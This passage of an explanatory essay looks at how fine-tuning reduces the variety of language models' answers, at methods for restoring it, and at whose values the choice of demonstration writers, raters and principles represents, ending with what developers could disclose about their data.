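| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT accounts for all of Think's net loss of variety and 58% of Instruct's. A third set of models, which had reinforcement learning but neither SFT nor DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

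Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before comparing answers. When they stopped Think from reasoning at all, its answers were no more varied, so the reasoning format wasn't what made them similar. The models' wording generally stayed as varied or became more varied during training, but they were expressing the same ideas in different words.

Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making many different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Fewer mistakes cannot justify the loss on questions about values, where Think lost 78% of its variety on a set of contested topics.

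SFT can reduce the variety of a model's answers even without preference training. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca and tested them on short stories and other brief writing tasks. Overlap between answers increased in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3 8B on stories, and its developers had already trained it to reason before answering.

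*The One-Word Census* found that Olmo's answers moved towards the most popular ones mainly during SFT, which suggests that SFT also makes different models more alike. Overall, SFT seems to cause a large part of the narrowing, and often most of it, though the share depends on the data and on the kind of variety. In the fiction study, for example, preference training did more than SFT to make repeated answers alike.

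None of this evidence about SFT can show how much variety a model loses when it learns from demonstrations written by people, because models wrote both Alpaca's answers and the Olmo 3 demonstrations that Karouzos and colleagues describe.

### Few writers, or one way of writing?

A small pool doesn't necessarily lack variety. Suppose that writers differ in some habit, such as average sentence length, and that the variance between writers in the wider population is $\sigma^2$. If a developer picks writers at random and writer $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the answers, the expected variance between writers in the data is

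$$\sigma^2 \left(1 - \sum_i w_i^2\right)$$

Forty writers who each wrote the same number of answers would preserve 97.5% of the variance. If one of them wrote half the answers and the other 39 split the rest equally, they would preserve about 74%. Two writers with equal shares would preserve 50%, and a single writer would preserve none.

In a team as large as InstructGPT's, the number of writers doesn't explain much homogenisation by itself. But developers don't pick writers at random, and screening, style guides and copied examples can all make the answers more alike, however many writers there are. Nobody has measured how much variety a style guide removes from a finished chat model.

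Model-written demonstrations are more uniform than human-written ones. *SCAR* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's answers followed a consistent structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while answers by different people varied more. It also found that this consistency affects how well SFT works, and proposed selecting training examples that are consistent in style. A developer may therefore have a practical reason to prefer uniform data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that model-written training data might also explain some of the similarity between rival models.

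Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that SFT makes models less varied because the models neglect patterns that are rare in the demonstrations and forget some of the variety they learned from the web. If so, an unusual writer's habits could disappear from the model's output even though the developer left them in the data.

Low-temperature sampling can hide a minority habit, but models write alike even without it. Jiang and colleagues found heavy repetition at temperature 1, and Milička and colleagues found that temperature had no systematic effect on style. A chatbot's standing instructions may matter more. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, with no change to its training, its style was closer to GPT-4's and GPT-4o's than to its own style with a short prompt.

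Preference training can make a model's answers even more alike if raters keep choosing similar ones. It greatly reduced the variety of Instruct's answers but had little effect on Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's answers were already so alike that there was almost no variety left to remove.

### Getting variety back

More varied demonstrations seem to help, at least for a while. Training Think's SFT version further on Instruct's broader data restored some of its lost variety, but DPO and reinforcement learning then removed the gain, and Instruct finished slightly less varied than Think. Instruct was also less accurate on school maths, at 80% compared with 93%, but this gap isn't a fair measure of how variety affects accuracy, because Instruct answers without reasoning first. The two datasets differed in several ways besides the number of teachers, so the number of teachers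 may not explain the restored variety.

Changing the loss is another option, and it works with the same demonstrations. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the writer's token. If $\gamma$ is 2, the usual loss is multiplied by 0.01 for a token with $p = 0.9$ and by 0.81 for a token with $p = 0.1$. The model therefore learns relatively more from the writer's unusual choices.

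Their own method, TOFU, combines this idea with fitting a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities to the demonstrations. Suppose 80% of writers open with a hedge and 20% don't. If sharpening squares the probabilities, the model fits the data when its own probabilities are 67% and 33%, because their squares are in the ratio 4 to 1. At temperature 1, the model's responses will then be more varied than the demonstrations.

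These are the results for Olmo 2 13B on brief writing tasks. Another model judged the quality of the answers.

| Training | Overlap between answers (Self-BLEU) | Quality, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Standard SFT | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR, an earlier method | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU reversed about three-quarters of the increase in overlap and lowered quality by 0.2 points. λ-PR produced the most variety and the worst answers. The loss of quality was larger in some maths tests. With TOFU, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B solved 88.0% of school problems at least once in several attempts, up from 81.7%, but the share of individual attempts that were correct fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, which makes it worse for someone who wants a single answer.

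Some of the extra variety comes from giving the demonstrators' rarer choices more weight, and some from preserving what the base model learned from the web, so it isn't necessarily the demonstrators' own.

Users can recover some variety with a prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 subjects, using five prompts that asked for originality in different ways. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. The most effective prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

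Fixing one of a model's habits may leave others in place. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tested ways to stop 20 models from reusing the same names in stories. Banning the most common names made the models overuse different ones. Controlling how names were sampled reduced the concentration by 89%, and keeping track of names already used raised the reduction to 95%. The models' plots still converged when they had no other prompt to work from.

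## Whose values the choice of writers can represent

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to their contractors, OpenAI's researchers and the customers who supplied prompts, rather than to human values in general. They acknowledged that these customers didn't represent everyone who used language models, let alone everyone the models affected. A customer's goals can also differ from its users' goals. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

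The researchers wanted to show that their method could align a model to one chosen group. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

The best choice of writers depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for people who judge a model's answers. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide, because they represent the public. Demonstrators could also have any of these roles.

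### A pool that mirrors the public

One proposal is to recruit writers who resemble the people a model affects. The best argument for this is that somebody has to decide when reasonable people disagree and no expert can settle the matter, and a developer's staff have no special right to do so. Coyne compares a random, representative group of annotators to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees with them. A representative pool is also the simplest way to learn what a community finds offensive.

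By this argument, a developer can't treat writers as representatives of the public and also reject candidates who disagree with its researchers, as OpenAI's screening test tended to do. Such screening makes sense if the writers' job is to extend the developer's judgement, but then they don't need to be representative. Coyne considers InstructGPT mainly an example of extension.

It is also unclear which population the pool of writers should mirror. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for general models such as ChatGPT, which have no obvious target population. It also notes that a model that matches a population will express harmful opinions as often as that population holds them. Even a large international project can have very few writers in a given language. Aya, for example, relied on one person for Zulu.

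### What recruitment alone can do

Suppose a developer recruits 100 people whose opinions mirror the public's, and 60 of them would answer yes to a question while 40 would answer no. Each writes one demonstration answering it, and the developer trains a model on all 100. If the model fits the data well, it gives "yes" a probability of 60%. If the software then always picks the most likely answer, every user gets "yes", and the 40% of the public who would answer no have no influence on what the model says.

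Random sampling would let the model answer "no" 40% of the time. But a user who asks once would still see only one view and might not learn that the other exists.

Recruiting more people from the minority may not help. The table shows what happens to the likeliest answer when the developer changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the pool of 100 | Demonstrations | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
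| None | 60 yes, 40 no | Yes |
| Nine people who would say no replace nine who would say yes | 51 yes, 49 no | Yes |
| The 40 who say no write two answers each | 60 yes, 80 no | No |
| The developer asks for neutral answers, and 90% of each side comply | 6 yes, 4 no, 90 neutral | Neutral |

Adding nine recruits has no visible effect on the answer, but a difference in how much people write reverses it. Telling writers to stay neutral makes the balance of opinion among them almost irrelevant. A developer could therefore recruit a perfectly representative pool and still determine the result through its instructions, or let the fastest writers determine it.

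A small pool of writers can misrepresent the public by chance. If a developer picks 40 people at random from a public that is split 60/40, there is about a 7% chance that most of them hold the minority view, and about a 6% chance of a tie. With 400 people, the minority view would almost never have a majority.

People may accept losing on one question if they win on others. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when there are many votes and everyone has a chance to be in the majority on some. That defence fails if the same 40% of people lose every time.

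Demographic balance is an even weaker tool, because people in the same group disagree. Suppose the pool is half women and half men, and 66% of the women and 54% of the men would say yes. The share of "yes" answers would be 60%. It would rise to 66% if the pool were all women and fall to 54% if it were all men, so "yes" would be the most likely answer in each case. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic details didn't help a model predict the ratings of people it hadn't seen in training.

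An answer can include both sides, although the example assumes that each demonstration takes only one. For open-ended questions, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of variety after fine-tuning to longer answers that combine information from several of the base model's answers. A minority view might therefore survive as a paragraph in every answer, depending on how the developer asks people to write as well as whom it hires.

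### More weight for the people most affected

Mirroring the public gives everyone an equal say, including people the answer doesn't affect. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, developers might give more weight to contractors from that group. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, offers a justification: fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also argues that justice requires paying particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off people in society.

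There is also the practical argument that people who would suffer a harm may notice it when others don't. Coyne points out that this calls for a varied pool more than a proportional one, since a proportional pool of 40 might include nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. For demonstrations, that could mean no answer mentions the group's concerns.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula for giving more weight to people who are badly served. If $n$ people give an answer the scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the developer combines them as

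$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{s_1^{1-\alpha} + s_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + s_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the ordinary average. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula doesn't apply directly, so the geometric mean replaces it. As $\alpha$ grows, the result approaches the score of the least satisfied person.

Suppose that 60 people rate a blunt answer 9 and 40 people rate it 2, while all 100 rate a cautious answer 6. The blunt answer scores higher on the ordinary average, 6.2 to 6. It scores lower on the geometric mean, 4.9 to 6, and also if only the least satisfied person counts, 2 to 6. Choosing $\alpha$ is therefore a decision about values, because it can change which answer ranks higher.

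Sorensen and colleagues warn that people's scores may not be comparable, since one person's 2 may mean the same as another's 5. An ordinary average can also give people with extreme views too much influence. Somebody also has to decide who is affected and by how much, and that decision can be as controversial as the original question.

Weighting doesn't solve the single-answer problem either. In the 60/40 example, giving each person in the minority a weight of more than 1.5 changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no", which leaves out the views of the 60% who favor "yes".

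### Principles that people could accept

Developers could instead choose principles first, then ask writers to apply them. Gabriel (2020) makes the best-known case for this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He argues that the task is to choose principles fairly when people continue to disagree, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found that theory, they couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, and imposing it on people who reasonably disagree would be a form of domination.

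Gabriel considers three ways of doing this. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are the most promising candidate, because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mainly prohibit things such as violence, and give little guidance on what an AI system should do otherwise. Rights to goods such as healthcare would offer more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

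Another method is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. He also thinks they would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that provides public services, so the method needs a clear description of the technology.

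The third approach is to combine people's actual views, by voting or by adding up preferences. But individual preferences are often inconsistent, and social choice theory shows that every consistent way of combining rankings violates some seemingly reasonable condition.

An apparent consensus may also be shallow. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But the guidelines differed on what these words meant. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa and Central Asia were among the underrepresented regions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that a consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion.

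If a developer had such principles, the writers' own backgrounds would matter less, but they would still matter. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. The person doing the work then has to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this room for judgement "alignment discretion" and argues that current methods leave too much of it unexamined. Demonstrators arguably have even more discretion than raters, because even when told to be fair, they have to word the whole answer themselves.

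In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop Gabriel's idea further. They argue that following human intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", is too incomplete a goal to guide AI systems in different settings, and they propose principles that result from fair processes. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions for AI. They conclude that none of these current methods gives a model's answers enough justification or political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree.

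### A developer that answers for its choices

A developer could also choose the values itself, publish them and accept responsibility for the results. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's *Model Spec* are steps in this direction, since both publicly describe how the company wants its models to behave. Writers then only have to apply the company's policy.

The main advantage of having the developer choose the values is that the public knows whom to blame. If a developer defers to a pool of writers, it can say that a harmful answer reflected their views, and nobody may end up responsible. Coyne warns about "responsibility laundering", in which developers present their writers as independent while still screening and instructing them. He also thinks that developers have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, especially in their style.

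But this approach gives a small number of people a great deal of influence over what the public reads. Publishing their choices lets others criticise them, without giving anyone else a vote. Coyne therefore recommends different roles for different subjects:

| Subject | Example | Whose judgement should count |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Excited or neutral tone | The developer's |
| Facts | A dose of medicine | People with relevant knowledge |
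| Offensiveness | Quoting offensive song lyrics | The community's |
| Political controversy | Whether to take a stance | A representative group's |

Having different groups judge different qualities of an answer is more persuasive than a single rule for everything, but it is easier to do with ratings than with demonstrations. A developer can ask separate groups to rate an answer's tone, accuracy and politics. A demonstration contains all three at once, and SFT trains the model on every word. To divide the work in the same way, several people would have to edit each demonstration, and someone would have to settle their disagreements.

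### Several views, or a different model for each group

These approaches all lead to one way of answering for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues describe three alternatives:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerable model can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies.
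- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Fine-tuning seems to work against the last of these. Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between models' survey answers and those of Americans, where 0 is a perfect match. The base model LLaMA scored 0.38, compared with 0.41 for a version fine-tuned on Alpaca's data and 0.52 for an early version of Tülu. The researchers suggest that training on more text from the target population might help, since the usual loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. That is a reason to choose representative demonstrators, provided the software samples answers instead of always choosing the most likely one.

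Presenting several views would be the most natural solution to the 60/40 example, because every user would see both sides. Current models don't do this very well. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eight models using 60 questions and a representative sample of 1,208 people from the US. The models averaged 0.35 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well their answers covered people's viewpoints. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief, which is when other views might be most useful.

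Developers can directly train a model to present several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single small model can learn to do this. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their views. Demonstrations could also teach a model to present several perspectives. The writers wouldn't need to hold every view they described, but they would need to know the views well enough to describe them fairly, and writers drawn from one part of society might not realise that some views exist.

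The main objection is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the limits are too wide, the model will give unfounded claims the same space as well-supported ones, and if they are too narrow, it will leave out views that many people hold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Long answers with several views also don't suit every request. The parent who asked about a smartphone, for example, may just want advice.

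Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that developers could adapt to the preferences of different groups. This would avoid forcing one compromise on everyone, but they noted that each model could still affect people outside its group. Someone would also have to choose the groups and make sure people could opt out.

It is also easy to mistake a change in a model's answers for an accurate one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, propose comparing the model with the real group before and after the change:

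$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the opinion distribution of group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's usual distribution, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when prompted to answer as a member of the group, and $D$ is a measure of distance. Suppose the model normally answers yes 50% of the time, 60% of the group would answer yes, and the model answers yes 90% of the time when prompted to answer as a member. If $D$ is the difference between the percentages, $\Delta_g$ is 10 − 30, or −20 points. The prompt moved the model's answers in the right direction but overshot, so they ended up further from the group's than before.

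This kind of mistake can be invisible in an overall average. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the combined rate of 50%.

### Group feedback and a five-country dataset

Practical attempts to choose whose values a model represents have mostly involved people who judge answers, because far more preference data than demonstration data includes information about the people who produced it.

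In Ali and colleagues' study of US and German raters, models trained on different groups' feedback differed by less than 0.05 points in emotional awareness and toxicity. One reason may be that raters within each group often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

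The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but averaging the ratings removes disagreement and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. A simpler explanation is that both methods use everyone's judgement. Requiring full agreement may have done badly because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, which left little data.

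Each group gained measurable influence, but it isn't clear that the groups benefited. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, so the study can't show whether conservatives, for example, would prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings. The sample also had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities, and both countries were wealthy and Western.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a problem that recruitment can't fix. They first surveyed nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four possible answers to each. The researchers had written or edited some of the answers to reflect opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones.

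People's preferences varied widely within every country, and most national averages would have described many citizens badly. The 21 models the researchers tested were much more alike. Nearly all their answers in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Raters usually choose between answers that models have written. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that refers to their faith, but even a perfectly representative group of raters can't express that preference if none of the candidate answers mentions faith. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

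To solve this, they asked one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the figure to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values, using several methods, including SFT on the preferred answers. With ordinary candidate answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance. With the more varied candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Varied answers from one model also worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

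The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions vary, which they can't do when only one person judges each prompt. But the dataset covers only five countries, and only 2,215 of the annotators belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In the training experiments, GPT-4o chose the preferred answers. The experiments therefore show that varied candidate answers make values easier to learn, but they don't show that a model trained on the dataset would represent the five countries.

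Demonstrators have an advantage here because they can write an answer that a model hasn't produced, such as a religious reply to a bereaved user. They lose this advantage if the developer's instructions rule out such replies or if they start from a chatbot's draft.

Models that adapt to a group or a writer have had mixed results. OpinionGPT's variants, trained on different groups' Reddit posts, moved closer to their own groups' survey answers but reproduced very little of the difference between groups. Orlikowski and colleagues' models learned individual raters' habits, but this didn't help with new raters. A model that adapts to individual writers may therefore represent those writers fairly well but reveal little about the public they came from.

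Another problem with systems that combine several groups' models is that the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose a system gives equal weight to three viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani's analysis implies that if the developer splits one of them into two similar versions, its share rises from a third to a half, even though nobody's opinions have changed.

### What a developer would have to publish

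Outsiders can't reliably work out whose values a model follows from its answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely models followed an organisation's way of making decisions. In one area, models that did so to very different degrees were about equally accurate. To judge the influence of demonstrators, people would need information about how the developer made the data:

| Information | What outsiders could learn | What OpenAI published for InstructGPT |
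|---|---|---|
| Writers' countries, languages, age, education, politics and religion, with the response rate | Which groups are missing | A survey with 19 replies and no figures on politics or religion |
| Amount of text per writer, by subject | Whether a few people wrote most answers on contested issues | Totals and averages for the whole project |
| Full instructions, sample answers and later rulings | Which decisions the developer made for the writers | A long extract from the instructions for judging answers |
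| Screening tests, with the number of people who failed | Whether the selection favoured certain opinions | The tests and cut-offs, but not the number who failed |

Developers would also have to disclose which answers a model wrote or edited, since the writers' backgrounds explain little if a chatbot produced most of the text. They would need to link the data in the first two rows, because separate totals wouldn't reveal whether one side of a politically balanced pool wrote nearly all the answers about immigration. Releasing the SFT-only model would let researchers check whether a stance appeared before preference training.

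Privacy limits how much detail developers can give about writers. Publishing the religion and politics of Aya's only Zulu writer would expose that person. Developers could combine small groups, or let independent auditors see the full records and publish only their conclusions.

Partial disclosure can mislead, for example if a company announces that its writers come from 50 countries but not that they all follow the same instructions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* uses the term "alignment-washing" for processes that create a false sense of ethical compliance.

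As of December 2026, no major developer appears to have published all this information for a current model. OpenAI and Anthropic still name only broad groups of workers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but no law appears to require developers to disclose who wrote the demonstrations, how they selected the writers or what instructions they gave them.
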